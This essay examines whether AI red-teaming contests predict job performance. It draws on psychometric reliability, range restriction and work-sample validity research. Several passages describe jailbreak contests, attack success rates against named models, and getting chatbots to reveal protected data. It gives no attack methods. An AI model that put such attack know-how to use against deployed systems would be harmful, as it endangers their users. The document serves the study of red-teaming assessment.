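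The 72 people Bozdemir and colleagues describe as an elite made up a third of the active field, so the result mainly shows a ceiling effect, meaning the test was too easy to rank its best players. The 72 might include a few people who could have solved 30 harder tasks and many who could have solved only one more. An employer could use this contest to reject people who struggle with the basics, but not to choose among those who finish.

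Results on the hardest task suggest that skill carried over from one task to another. The paper switches between counting players and counting teams, but its figures imply that 123 teams solved all of the other ten tasks, and that 72 of these (59%) also solved the hardest one. Of the 47 teams that tried the hardest task without having solved all the others, only two solved it. The gap would be much smaller if success on each task were independent of success on the rest. Some of it may reflect time, because teams that had finished everything else had also shown that they were willing to keep going.

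Knowledge seems to matter more than contest experience. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analyses a security contest in which the highest individual scores went to players who rated their own expertise in AI and security contests highly. Yet eight of the top ten had attended two or fewer earlier contests, and four of those eight had attended none. One player with a single earlier contest earned 60% of their three-person team's points. This is encouraging for employers, who would rather measure knowledge than familiarity with a format. It is less encouraging if most players were newcomers, because eight of the top ten would then be unremarkable.

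### Skill and hours

Most contests let people enter as many attempts as they like, so the final score mixes skill with time. In the Arena, the 50 entrants with the most attempts made about 88% of all attempts, and the 50 with the most successes had about 88% of all successes. If these are mostly the same people, they and everyone else succeeded on about 3% of their attempts. The top entrants would then have won by trying more often.

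Dziemian and colleagues interpret the same distribution as a sign that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. The equal shares neither show nor rule out that these participants were skilled. Entrants could choose their targets, and some models were much harder to attack than others, with attacks succeeding 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. A 3% success rate against the toughest model therefore indicates far more skill than the same rate against the weakest. Strong entrants may also have moved on to hard targets once they had beaten the easy ones, which would lower their success rates.

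However, the contest's results suggest that effort matters. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. If that holds for individuals, a contestant who spends twice as many hours will score roughly twice as high.

Persistence is useful in a red teamer and may well be a lasting trait, so a contest ranking could be highly reliable because the same persistent people top it every time. But it could also be reliable because the same people have the most free time to compete. Free time for a hobby is also fairly stable from month to month, and it matters much less once someone is paid to work full days. High reliability shows that a test measures something lasting, but not whether that is persistence or free time.

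Scoring by speed does not necessarily solve the problem. In the 2025 capture-the-flag contest, the median time to a first success was 13.6 hours from the contest's opening, but about 20 minutes from when the team first opened a task. Most of the longer figure reflects time zones, jobs and sleep. A contest that breaks ties by time since opening, or awards prizes to the earliest finishers, favors people who were free that day.

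An employer can control most of this by giving every candidate the same targets, the same number of attempts and the same amount of time once they start. Public contests can't easily do this, but their organisers could publish target-adjusted success rates alongside the totals.

### Good at one task and poor at the next

Even with equal time and equal targets, a large source of error remains, which researchers call person-by-task variation. On most practical tests, people who do well on one task often do badly on the next, in ways that neither their overall ability nor the difficulty of the tasks explains.

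*Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) compared five sets of data on hands-on tests. Three came from schools, where pupils did tasks such as finding out which paper towel absorbs the most water. The other two came from the American military, where Navy machinist's mates did 11 tasks in a ship's engine room and Marine riflemen did 35, ranging from installing a field telephone to setting up a helicopter landing zone.

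| Group tested | People | Share of variation that is person-by-task | Reliability of one task | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils, science | 50 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Pupils, mathematics | 105 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| Pupils, Californian science assessment | 120 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 26 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 150 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

Person-by-task variation was the largest source of error in every group. Making the tasks more alike reduced this error less than one might expect. In one exercise, pupils connected six sealed boxes to a circuit to work out what was inside each, and their relative standing changed considerably from box to box even though the tasks were nearly identical. Shavelson and colleagues add that tasks chosen to be alike may no longer represent the whole subject. Likewise, a test made of ten similar jailbreaks may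 not represent red-teaming as a whole.

The scorers, by contrast, added almost no error, and the researchers concluded that one well-trained scorer might be enough. This may not carry over to red teaming, because the military examiners marked each step of a procedure as right or wrong, which is much easier than deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

Clinical exams show a similar pattern. Candidates do a different task at each of a series of stations, such as examining a patient or explaining a diagnosis. For a three-station medical school admissions test, *A generalizability study of the medical judgment vignettes interview* attributes 42% of the variation in scores to lasting differences between the 29 participants and 51% to person-by-station variation, meaning that how participants compared with each other changed from station to station. The review *Assessment architecture,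 scoring, and evidence of quality in objective structured clinical examinations* found reliabilities from about 0.61 to 0.86 in selected studies of dental exams. Reliability seemed to depend partly on the number and choice of stations.

Some skills vary less from task to task. *When less is more* examines a test of how well health students work in teams. With only two stations, nearly 70% of the variation in individual scores came from differences between students, and 18% from person-by-station variation. A plausible reason is that teamwork is much the same at every station, while knowing how to treat one condition helps little with another.

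Red teaming could resemble either. The 2025 contest suggests a fairly general skill, since almost all the teams that solved the last task had also solved every other one. But most of those tasks involved getting a chatbot to reveal protected data, which is a small part of the job. The Arena had a wider range of tasks, and Dziemian and colleagues found that the strategies that worked best against agents that write code were mostly different from those that worked best against agents that operate a computer's screen or call other software. Someone who knows only one set of strategies would do well in one setting and poorly in the others. Eliciting outputs and judging how harmful they are probably differ even more.

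Most of these estimates come from studies in which everyone took each task once, on the same day, so researchers can't tell whether a candidate is consistently poor at a task or just did badly on it that day. The 1993 team acknowledged this in a 1999 follow-up, *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, after other researchers had pointed it out. Their earlier report includes one small study that can separate the two, in which 26 pupils did two science tasks in May and again in October. Pupils who did better on one task in May often did better on the other in October, and these unpredictable combinations of person, task and day made up 59% of the variation. Another 32% was stable person-by-task variation, and only 4% was lasting differences between pupils overall. The reliability of a single task on a single day was 0.04. Nearly everyone scored high, so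 this test also had a ceiling effect, and 26 pupils are too few for precise estimates.

If people stay good at particular tasks over time, a hiring test should include the tasks that matter most in the job. If their performance mostly varies from one half-hour to the next, the choice of tasks matters less and the number of tasks matters more. Nobody has compared these two explanations for red teaming, so a sensible employer would use several tasks from different parts of the job and, where possible, spread them over two sittings.

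### How many tasks a test needs

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows as a test gets longer. If one task has reliability *ρ*, then the average score on *k* comparable tasks has reliability

*ρₖ* = *kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

The formula works because a person's lasting skill affects every task in the same direction, while errors that differ from task to task partly cancel out. If one task has a reliability of 0.20, near the middle of the range in the table, then four tasks give 0.50 and eight give 0.67. Reaching 0.80 takes 16 tasks, since 16 × 0.20 / (1 + 15 × 0.20) = 0.80, and reaching 0.90 takes 36. The surgical exam fits this pattern. Its eight stations had a reliability of 0.70, and the researchers estimated that it would take 14 to exceed 0.80.

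Most red-teaming screens are far shorter. A jailbreak puzzle is only one task, and a five-hour take-home assignment on one target may be little better, because the score depends on whether that target suits the candidate. Sixteen 15-minute tasks would take four hours and probably produce a more reliable score, but they would not capture the slow, exploratory work that a longer assignment can.

Low reliability also limits how well a test can predict anything. The attenuation formula multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the test's reliability, just as it does with the reliability of performance ratings. Suppose that red-teaming skill and later job performance would correlate at 0.50 if both were measured perfectly. A single task with a reliability of 0.20 would correlate with perfectly measured performance at only 0.22, while a 16-task test with a reliability of 0.80 would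 reach 0.45. If the employer's performance ratings have a reliability of 0.52, the observed correlations fall to 0.16 and 0.32. An employer that tries a single puzzle and finds almost no relationship with later ratings therefore can't conclude that the skill is irrelevant to the job.

Adding tasks doesn't correct for problems that affect the whole sitting, such as a migraine or a broken internet connection. It also helps only if the tasks are hard enough to separate the candidates. In the 2025 contest, 98% of the active players solved the easiest task, so ten more like it would have barely helped rank them. An employer that wants to compare strong candidates needs tasks that roughly half of them can solve.

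### Whether the same people do well twice

All of this evidence is indirect. A direct test would check whether people who do well in one red-teaming contest also do well in the next, but no published study appears to have followed the same people from one contest to another. Some names recur near the top of leaderboards, but this isn't enough to show that the skill is stable, because people who enter every contest have more chances to appear there.

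Research on other jobs offers a rough guide to how stable red-teaming skill might be. *Work Samples as Measures of Performance* (Smith, 1991) describes a review of studies in which people took a practical test and later a similar, usually longer one. The median correlation between the two was 0.49 for manual tasks and 0.75 for tests of decision-making. The reviewers warned that such figures are closer to reliabilities than to evidence about job performance, but reliability is what matters for judging whether a skill is stable. If red teaming is similar, a person's result in one contest would predict their result in another moderately well.

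*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) offers a more pessimistic comparison, from a contest between AI systems. It compares teams' scores on a public set of industrial tasks with their scores on a hidden set. In the planning part of the contest, the two rankings correlated at 0.69 across 20 teams. In the execution part, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, and the team that led on the public set with 73 points scored 45 on the hidden one. With only 13 teams, the true correlation for execution could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.45. The teams also submitted programs they had tuned to the public tasks, which a human candidate facing new targets can't do to the same extent. Still, the organisers could see the difference between the two sets of scores only because they had a second set of tasks.

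Gray Swan may already have the data for a proper study of people, since it has run several contests on the same platform. The analysis would start by matching entrants' accounts across two contests and merging near-copies of an attack, so that one idea counts once. A mixed model could then estimate, for each attempt:

log-odds of success = target model + scenario + person + (person × scenario) + (person × contest)

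Log-odds express a probability in a form that suits this kind of model. The first two terms adjust for difficulty, so nobody gains by choosing easy targets. The person term is the lasting skill that an employer wants to measure. The two terms in brackets capture how much a person's standing changes between scenarios and between contests. If the person term varies much more than these two, a contest ranking is a fairly stable measure of skill.

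A simpler analysis would correlate people's results in the first contest with their results in the second, once for total successes and once for the adjusted success rate. If only the totals correlate, contests mainly measure stamina and free time. With 100 repeat entrants and a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.63, which is precise enough to be useful. The main difficulty is that people who did badly the first time are less likely to come back. This narrows the range of scores and would probably make the correlation look too low, so the study should also report the dropouts' scores.

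Organisers can learn something about whether skill is stable from a single contest. The Arena's two main waves used different scenarios, so Gray Swan could compare each entrant's adjusted success rates in the two waves. An employer can do the same on a small scale by giving applicants two short tests with different targets, a week apart, and correlating the scores. Even a rough answer would require several dozen applicants. Most employers that hire based on a challenge don't seem to have tried this.

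## What hiring research says about work samples and other tests

A test can consistently rank people on something the job doesn't need. Hiring researchers have spent more than a century checking which tests predict performance in other occupations. *The validity and utility of selection methods in personnel psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of this research, covering 19 methods. Work samples, in which candidates perform tasks taken from the job, are the method most like a red-teaming challenge. Schmidt and Hunter estimated their validity at 0.54, the highest on the list.

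The best current estimate is 0.33. In the earlier example of 100 new hires, about 30 of the 50 highest scorers would then be better performers, down from about 34.

### How researchers measure validity

In a predictive study, an employer tests its applicants, hires some of them, waits until it can judge their work, and correlates their test scores with their performance ratings. A concurrent study avoids the wait by testing existing employees and comparing their scores with their current ratings.

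Concurrent studies, which test current employees, are quicker and far more common, but employees differ from applicants. They have less reason to try hard, and less reason to fake their answers on a personality test. They may also do well on a work sample because the job taught them the task, in which case the result is weak evidence about how to choose among newcomers.

A different weakness of predictive studies is that the employer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed. The cleanest design is to test every applicant, hide the scores and hire on other grounds, but few employers want to pay for a test they won't use in hiring.

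A single study is usually too small to estimate a test's validity precisely. If a test has a true validity of 0.30 and a firm tries it on 60 employees, the correlation it finds would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.12. About a third of such studies would find a correlation below 0.18 or above 0.42.

Researchers therefore pool many studies in a meta-analysis. They start by averaging the correlations, with more weight for larger studies:

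average *r* = Σ *nᵢrᵢ* / Σ *nᵢ*

where *nᵢ* is the number of people in each study and *rᵢ* its correlation. If a study of 50 people finds 0.10 and a study of 150 finds 0.34, the average is 0.28. The researchers then look at how much the studies disagree and subtract the disagreement that chance would produce in samples of that size. Any variation left over suggests that the test works better in some settings than in others.

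They usually also adjust the average for two problems that make a test look weaker than it is. One is random error in the performance ratings, which the attenuation formula corrects for. The other is range restriction, which means that scores vary less when researchers can study only the people an employer hired.

### How the estimate for work samples fell

The figure of 0.54 comes from a 1984 meta-analysis by Hunter and Hunter, who didn't list the studies they used. *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth et al., 2005) re-examined the studies that the major reviews had cited and found serious problems, especially in an influential 1974 review by Asher and Sciarrino.

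Some of the "work samples" in that review were written tests of job knowledge. Some studies had compared only the top third of people with the bottom third, which would inflate a true correlation of 0.33 to about 0.39. In other studies, the person who rated an employee's work had also run the test or knew the employee's score. Roth and colleagues pooled six of these contaminated correlations separately and found an average of 0.69.

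The sounder studies averaged 0.26, or 0.33 after a correction for random error in the performance measures. The corrected average was 0.40 for studies published up to 1982 and 0.31 for later ones, both well short of 0.54. Results were about the same for supervisors' ratings and objective measures of performance, and differed little between military and civilian jobs.

Roth and colleagues did not correct for range restriction, because they had too little information about it. Only one of their correlations came from a study of applicants.

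In 2022 Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens published a new ranking of selection methods, in which work samples again had a validity of 0.33. Their paper is best known for arguing that earlier researchers had overcorrected for range restriction. That argument lowered the estimates for some other tests, but Roth and colleagues had already lowered the estimate for work samples to 0.33 by using better data. The argument also affects whether 0.33 is too low.

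### Range restriction

Suppose eight people apply for a job and the firm hires all of them. The table shows their test scores and their later performance, where 8 is the best on both.

| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later performance | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

The correlation across all eight is 0.76. If the firm had hired only the four highest scorers, it would have data only for the right half of the table, where the correlation is zero. The firm would conclude that the test was worthless, even though it had picked the four best performers.

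The effect is usually milder than this. Let *U* be the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores of those hired. If the employer hired on the test score alone, then

*r* among applicants = *U* × *r* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1))

where *r* on the right is the correlation among the people hired. When an employer takes the top half of a large pool whose scores follow a bell curve, *U* is about 1.66. A test with a validity of 0.50 among applicants then shows a correlation of only 0.33 among employees, and the formula turns the 0.33 back into 0.50.

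### The argument that researchers had overcorrected

Both sides of the dispute accept this kind of formula but disagree about what value of *U* to use. Most studies don't report *U*, so researchers usually averaged the values they could find and applied the average to every study in a meta-analysis.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that this was a mistake. Values of *U* come mostly from predictive studies, because concurrent studies have no applicants' scores to compare with. In a predictive study, the employer may have used the test to hire, which can greatly narrow the range of scores among those hired. But about 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses were concurrent, and in those the employers had almost always hired their staff by some other method.

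Two firms might each find a correlation of 0.30 between test scores and job performance among their employees. The first hired the top half of its applicants on the test alone, so the true validity is about 0.46. The second hired on references unrelated to the test and tested its staff later. Its employees' scores vary about as much as applicants' scores would, so the true validity is close to 0.30. Applying the first firm's *U* to both would overstate the second firm's result by about half.

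Scores from a real hiring method usually correlate with scores on the new test, since strong candidates tend to do well on both. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the correlation must be about 0.70 before the narrower range of scores among employees has much effect, and they report that different kinds of tests almost always correlate at less than 0.50. If the correlation is 0.50 and the firm hired the top half of applicants by the old method, the standard deviation of employees' scores on the new test is still 92% of the applicants'.

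Where the team had no sound basis for estimating *U*, it made no correction and accepted that the result might be somewhat low, an approach it calls the principle of conservative estimation. One of the journal's reviewers began their review with "Why didn't you publish this 40 years ago". In SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, Sackett calls the study "the most important paper of my career."

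### The revised estimates

The table compares the 1998 estimates with the revised ones. In a structured interview, all candidates answer the same job-related questions and are scored with the same guide, while an unstructured interview is closer to a free conversation. Tests of general mental ability measure reasoning, much as IQ tests do.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Lower 80% credibility value |
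|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| General mental ability, older studies | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| General mental ability, studies from this century | – | 0.22 | about 0.08 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

The 0.22 comes from *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which pooled 153 samples with 40,740 people. The average correlation before corrections was 0.16. Sackett is one of its authors, so it isn't independent support for the 2022 paper. The authors suggest that manufacturing jobs dominated the older data, while employers now also judge people on teamwork, which reasoning tests predict less well.

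Critics suspected that many of the newer studies were designed to show that a new test beat the old ones, which would make mental ability look like a weak predictor. Sackett, Berry and colleagues' *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (2023) reports a preliminary but direct check of this objection. Validities for mental ability were similar in studies that found an advantage for a new test, studies that tested for one without finding it, and studies that did not test for one.

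These figures are for single methods, and combinations have higher validity. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of every possible combination of one to five common methods. The average was 0.47 with the revised estimates and 0.51 with the old ones, so the revision only slightly lowers the validity an employer can expect from using several methods.

The biggest change is in the value of adding a mental ability test. Under the old figures, removing it from a set of six methods lowered validity by 0.20. Under the revised figures, removing it lowers validity by only 0.05, from 0.61 to 0.56. *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* likewise concludes that leaving these tests out generally has little or no effect on validity. This matters to employers partly because average scores on mental ability tests differ widely between racial groups.

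### Why the spread matters

The last column of the table, the lower 80% credibility value, reflects how much a method's validity varies across settings. It is the mean validity minus 1.28 standard deviations of the validities across settings. If those validities follow a bell curve, the method's validity is higher than this value in nine settings out of ten. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the mean validity instead.

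The middle 80% of validities runs from 0.18 to 0.66 for structured interviews, but only from about 0.21 to 0.45 for work samples. If an employer picked one of each at random from the settings researchers have studied, the work sample would be the better predictor about a third of the time, even though work samples have a lower average validity. Choosing a work sample would also make the employer slightly less likely to end up with a test that barely predicts performance. About one unstructured interview in ten has no validity or would lead the employer to prefer the worse candidates.

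Some of the variation arises because tests with the same label can be very different. Two employers may both say they use structured interviews, but one has trained its interviewers and based its questions on a careful study of the job, while the other has copied a list from the internet. Sackett and colleagues give the example of assessment centres, which put candidates, mostly for management jobs, through a series of simulated exercises. The results of these exercises predict performance better when the assessors include both psychologists and managers than when they all come from one group.

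Studies also differ in what they count as good performance. Some supervisors rate only how well people do their tasks, while others also consider whether they help colleagues or follow rules, and published studies often don't report which kind of rating they used.

An employer can control the quality of its own test, but it can't infer the test's validity from a table of averages. Sackett and colleagues advise looking for studies of similar jobs and considering the low end of the validity range as well as the mean. An employer that needs to avoid a bad result might reasonably prefer a method whose validity is lower on average but varies less.

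### The critics' case

The revision met strong resistance. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) sets out conditions under which range restriction can be serious even in studies of current staff.

*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) argues that the amount of restriction depends on the test. Employees' scores have about 90% of the applicants' standard deviation on personality tests, but closer to 70% on mental ability tests. Making no correction amounts to assuming 100% for both. The paper also notes that an employer's old and new methods may measure the same thing, as when a firm replaces a written reasoning test with a computer game that tests reasoning. Scores on the two would then correlate strongly, so the restriction would be large even though the firm had never used the game to hire.

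They solve this by estimating the spread among applicants from national data and reducing it somewhat, because people who apply for the same job are more alike than applicants in general. A 1994 study that Sackett co-wrote found that the right reduction for one mental ability test was about 10%.

Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they favour correcting when the necessary information exists. Most concurrent studies don't report how the employer originally chose its staff, and the team thinks severe restriction is too uncommon to affect the averages much.

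Both sides cite a 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and colleagues. Oh, Mendoza and Le quote its conclusion that concurrent and predictive studies find roughly equal correlations, which suggests similar amounts of restriction. But as Sackett and colleagues point out, the quoted sentence goes on to say that correlations were lower in predictive studies where the employer had used the test to hire. For mental ability tests, the averages were:

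- 0.34 in concurrent studies
- 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer did not use the scores
- 0.26 in predictive studies where it did

This pattern supports Sackett's main point, because the lowest correlations come from the studies where range restriction should be worst. The evidence is indirect, though, since the three groups of studies may have differed in other ways.

Sackett's side also has the stronger argument about how much to correct the correlation for mental ability. In an influential 1983 analysis, Hunter estimated that the standard deviation of employees' scores was only 67% of that of applicants' scores. Two other researchers later rechecked the reports behind that analysis and got 77%, which becomes 86% after the 10% reduction. The standard formula raises a correlation of 0.30 among employees to 0.42 if the figure is 67%, but only to 0.34 if it is 86%.

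Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object to the ranking as a whole. The ranking corrects only some methods for range restriction, so a gap between two methods may come from the correction rather than the methods themselves. They recommend "considered estimation", which would treat range restriction the same way for every method and show how much the results change under different assumptions.

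Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, reply that conservative estimation is a narrow principle about when to correct, and that most of the complaints are about other choices in the 2022 paper. They may be right, but an uncorrected estimate still isn't comparable with a corrected one.

The 0.33 figure for work samples includes no correction for range restriction. The next table shows how much that correction can matter by applying the standard formula under different assumptions.

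| Employees' standard deviation as a share of applicants' | Validity of work samples |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.45 |
| 55% | 0.54 |

If the true share is 70%, work samples may be as good as structured interviews or slightly better, so which of the two ranks higher is uncertain. A return to 0.54 is much less plausible because it would require more range restriction than if every employer had hired the top half of its applicants on the work sample alone, and most of these studies tested people already in the job.

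An outside comparison gives a similar range. *Validity of constructed-response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a recent meta-analysis of admissions tests, summarises Sackett's position as raising validity estimates by 0–30% to correct for range restriction and random error together. His critics would raise them by 30% to more than 70%, according to the same paper. The raw estimate of 0.26 for work samples becomes 0.26 to 0.34 with Sackett's adjustment and 0.34 to 0.44 or more with the critics'.

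Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomes the lower estimates but calls any use of corrected validities in selection "a dubious practice". On that view, the figure to use for work samples is the uncorrected 0.26. But employers want to know how well a test works for applicants, so a correction is reasonable in principle when there is good evidence for how large it should be.

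The dispute continues, mostly over mental ability tests. Several of the critics co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025). Work samples are moderately useful under either side's assumptions, with a validity between the high 0.20s and the mid 0.40s.

### Samples and signs

In 1968, the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell distinguished two ways of predicting how someone will behave. An employer can look for a sign, which is a trait that should matter in the job, such as intelligence or conscientiousness, or take a sample of the behaviour itself. For a delivery driver, a reaction-time test measures a sign, while a drive around the block provides a sample.

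The argument for work samples is that people tend to keep behaving as they already do. *Predicting Performance in Higher Education Using Proximal Predictors* quotes Asher and Sciarrino's version of this idea, that the best information has "a point-to-point correspondence" with what the employer wants to predict.

The revised ranking mostly supports this. Sackett and colleagues note that the five best methods are all specific to a job: structured interviews, job knowledge tests, work samples, assessment centres, and questionnaires about candidates' past, scored by which answers have predicted performance before. Interviews count as job-specific because good ones ask what candidates did in situations like those they will face at work. General tests of ability and personality do worse on average.

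Work samples resemble the job more closely than interviews do, but in current estimates they don't predict performance any better. Range restriction may explain part of this. Another likely reason is that a work sample covers only a few tasks, while an interviewer can ask about several years of work in an hour. Likeability may also influence both interviewers and supervisors, which would raise the correlation between interview scores and performance ratings without leading to better hires.

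Hiring researchers distinguish between what people can do (maximum performance) and what they usually do (typical performance), and this difference may matter too. When the US Army tested soldiers by having them repair a broken radio, most probably tried their best, because the test was short and someone was watching. A supervisor's annual rating also depends on how hard the person works on an ordinary day, which a short test can miss.

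Samples also measure traits. *Admission testing for higher education* describes the common assumption that they measure a mixture of the abilities and other qualities that the real task requires. Roth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between work samples and mental ability tests, and military studies that corrected for range restriction suggest that it could be as high as 0.48. A work sample therefore partly measures the same thing as a mental ability test. In Roth and colleagues' analysis, adding a work sample to a mental ability test raised validity by only 0.06, half the gain of 0.12 that Schmidt and Hunter's figures had implied.

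Another problem with ranking samples and signs together is that intelligence is a trait, while interviews and work samples are methods that can measure almost anything. Hough and Oswald (2023), in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, argue that structure alone doesn't explain why structured interviews do well. Ideally, these interviews do well because they measure the same skills and qualities as the performance ratings, which is more likely if the employer analysed the job first. An employer that copies the format of a good interview but asks about the wrong skills shouldn't expect a validity of 0.42.

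*Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025) examines interviews according to what they measure. Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024) reports that the analysis covered more than 30,000 people and that interviews explained 9% of the variation in job performance. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.30, about midway between the revised estimates for structured and unstructured interviews, though the article presents it as damning.

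Situational judgement tests fall between samples and signs. They describe a problem at work and ask candidates what they would do, or how good various responses are. Sackett and colleagues put their validity at 0.26. *The validity of single-response situational judgment tests* (2025), a meta-analysis of a newer form of these tests, found 0.20 after corrections, although most of its studies took place in laboratories where little was at stake. Roth and colleagues found that scores on situational judgement tests correlated with work-sample scores at 0.13. This is an average of only three correlations, but it suggests that describing the right action and carrying it out can be different skills.

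Work samples also favour people who have done the job before. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (National Academies, 1991) raises the possibility that they partly measure experience rather than aptitude. That is fine if the employer needs someone who can do the job without training, but a firm that plans to train its recruits could reject people who would have overtaken the more experienced candidates within a few months.

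Sackett and colleagues don't recommend work samples or job knowledge tests for entry-level jobs whose skills people learn after they are hired. Where training is long and expensive, they still consider mental ability tests the best available predictor, because they are very good at predicting how well people learn. An advantage of work samples is that candidates can improve through study and practice, so an employer can tell someone who fails what to work on before trying again.

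## Whether those findings carry over to red teaming

The validity of 0.33 for work samples comes from studies of other jobs, none of which involved attacking AI models. An employer that cites it in support of a red-teaming challenge is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. Work samples predict performance in many jobs.
2. A red-teaming challenge is a work sample.
3. Red teaming resembles the jobs that researchers have studied.

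If all three are true, a red-teaming challenge should predict performance about as well as work samples do elsewhere.

The evidence about other jobs is strong. Most of the studies measured job performance by supervisors' ratings, but objective measures gave much the same validity, so relying on ratings probably hasn't distorted the average.

A machine shop supervisor can see a badly made part, but a manager of red teamers often can't tell whether a month without findings reflects a safe model or a poor search. A hiring challenge could therefore predict managers' ratings quite well and still be little help in predicting how many flaws a tester will miss.

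### How much of the job a challenge covers

A jailbreak puzzle is a practical exercise, as a work sample should be, but it covers only eliciting failures, which is one of the five parts of the job.

Penetration testing has the same gap between puzzles and work. *Examining Penetration Tester Behavior in the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition* (Meyers, Almassari and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes capture-the-flag contests from those that imitate a professional assignment. In the 2019 final of the American collegiate contest, ten student teams spent three days attacking a fictional bank's network. They had to find vulnerabilities, document them and suggest fixes.

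Interviews with 18 teams from the 2018 and 2019 finals suggest what a flag puzzle leaves out. In *An Examination of Industry Standards of Success within Penetration Testing Groups*, Ducoste, Bleiman and colleagues compared the teams' views of success with the industry's standards, which cover methods, information gathering, attacks, the number and quality of findings, and reporting. All 18 teams mentioned the quality of their findings, and 12 mentioned the number. Teams also mentioned things outside the standards, such as relationships within the team. One team had scattered its notes so widely that its members weren't sure which computers they had already broken into, a kind of failure that a puzzle for one person can't reveal.

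Flag puzzles also cover a narrow range of topics. A review of almost 16,000 written solutions, cited by Meyers and colleagues, found that most puzzles dealt with cryptography and network security and neglected the human side, such as tricking people into giving up information. The human side may be more relevant to red teamers, who often attack a model by talking to it.

How much a narrow test loses depends on whether people who are good at one part of the job tend to be good at the others. Suppose that the five parts matter equally and that every pair of them correlates at *c*. The correlation between any one part and overall performance is then

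*r* = √((1 + 4*c*) / 5)

Suppose also that a puzzle predicts skill at eliciting failures with a validity of 0.50, and is related to the rest of the job only through that skill. Its validity for the whole job is 0.50 times *r*:

| Correlation between parts of the job (*c*) | Correlation of elicitation with the whole job | Puzzle's validity for the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
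| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

A puzzle is a reasonable shortcut if the skills that red teaming requires are closely correlated, but it loses more than half of its predictive power if they are unrelated. No published study seems to have measured these correlations among red teamers. An employer can avoid depending on them by also having candidates judge outputs and write up what they find.

### A job that changes with each model

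Red-teaming tests can go out of date faster than tests for a trade like bricklaying, where a test from ten years ago would still be good. A jailbreak test from two years ago might contain only attacks that every current model refuses. The shift from chatbots to agents has also changed the skills that red teaming requires.

This matters most if the challenge mainly rewards knowledge of current tricks. Someone who has memorised this month's working attacks could win easily and have no advantage a year later. The advantage should last longer if the challenge rewards working out how an unfamiliar system fails, but an ordinary contest score doesn't distinguish that ability from knowledge of current attacks.

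Research on other jobs can still be relevant to red teaming even though the work changes. Many jobs have changed a great deal since researchers began studying work samples, and validities differ little between military and civilian work. The average validity for other jobs is a sensible starting estimate for a new one, but the uncertainty around it should be wider than for a job that researchers have studied directly.

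### No direct evidence

No published study appears to link a challenge score from before hiring to later performance as an AI red teamer.

Gray Swan, Anthropic and Silent Signal all have some of the necessary data from their own screens, but none has published a correlation between screening results and later work.

A firm as small as Silent Signal can't settle the question alone. If it found a correlation of 0.33 among its 14 hires, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.24 to 0.73, so the test could be useless or excellent.

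### Tests for other security jobs

Employers have used aptitude tests for computer security for years, but most of the evidence concerns exams and training courses. SANS, a security training company, sells a 50-question test, half on aptitude and half on basic skills. It advertises the test as a way to identify candidates who are likely to succeed in cybersecurity. As evidence, SANS cites a positive correlation between test scores and scores on the certification exams for its courses, but doesn't give the size of the correlation. People who do well on one computer security exam will usually do well on another, whether or not they are good at the job. SANS's guide to the scores consists mostly of recommendations for which SANS courses to take next.

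Military tests have better evidence, but it is also about performance in training. *Development of a Cyber/Information Technology Knowledge Test* (Trippe, Moriarty and colleagues, 2014) describes a test for American recruits and compares their scores with their final grades in technical courses. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (2022), a Swedish study that reviews this research, gives the correlation as 0.64. The general test of verbal and mathematical ability that all American recruits take had a higher correlation with grades, 0.73, and adding the cyber test improved the prediction by only 0.05.

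The American test had to fit into about 20 minutes and run on the military's existing testing system, so the designers more or less had to use multiple-choice questions. But when they asked 50 Air Force and Navy specialists to rate 12 abilities, four of the five rated most important involved communication, including writing. A multiple-choice test of technical knowledge leaves out most of those communication skills.

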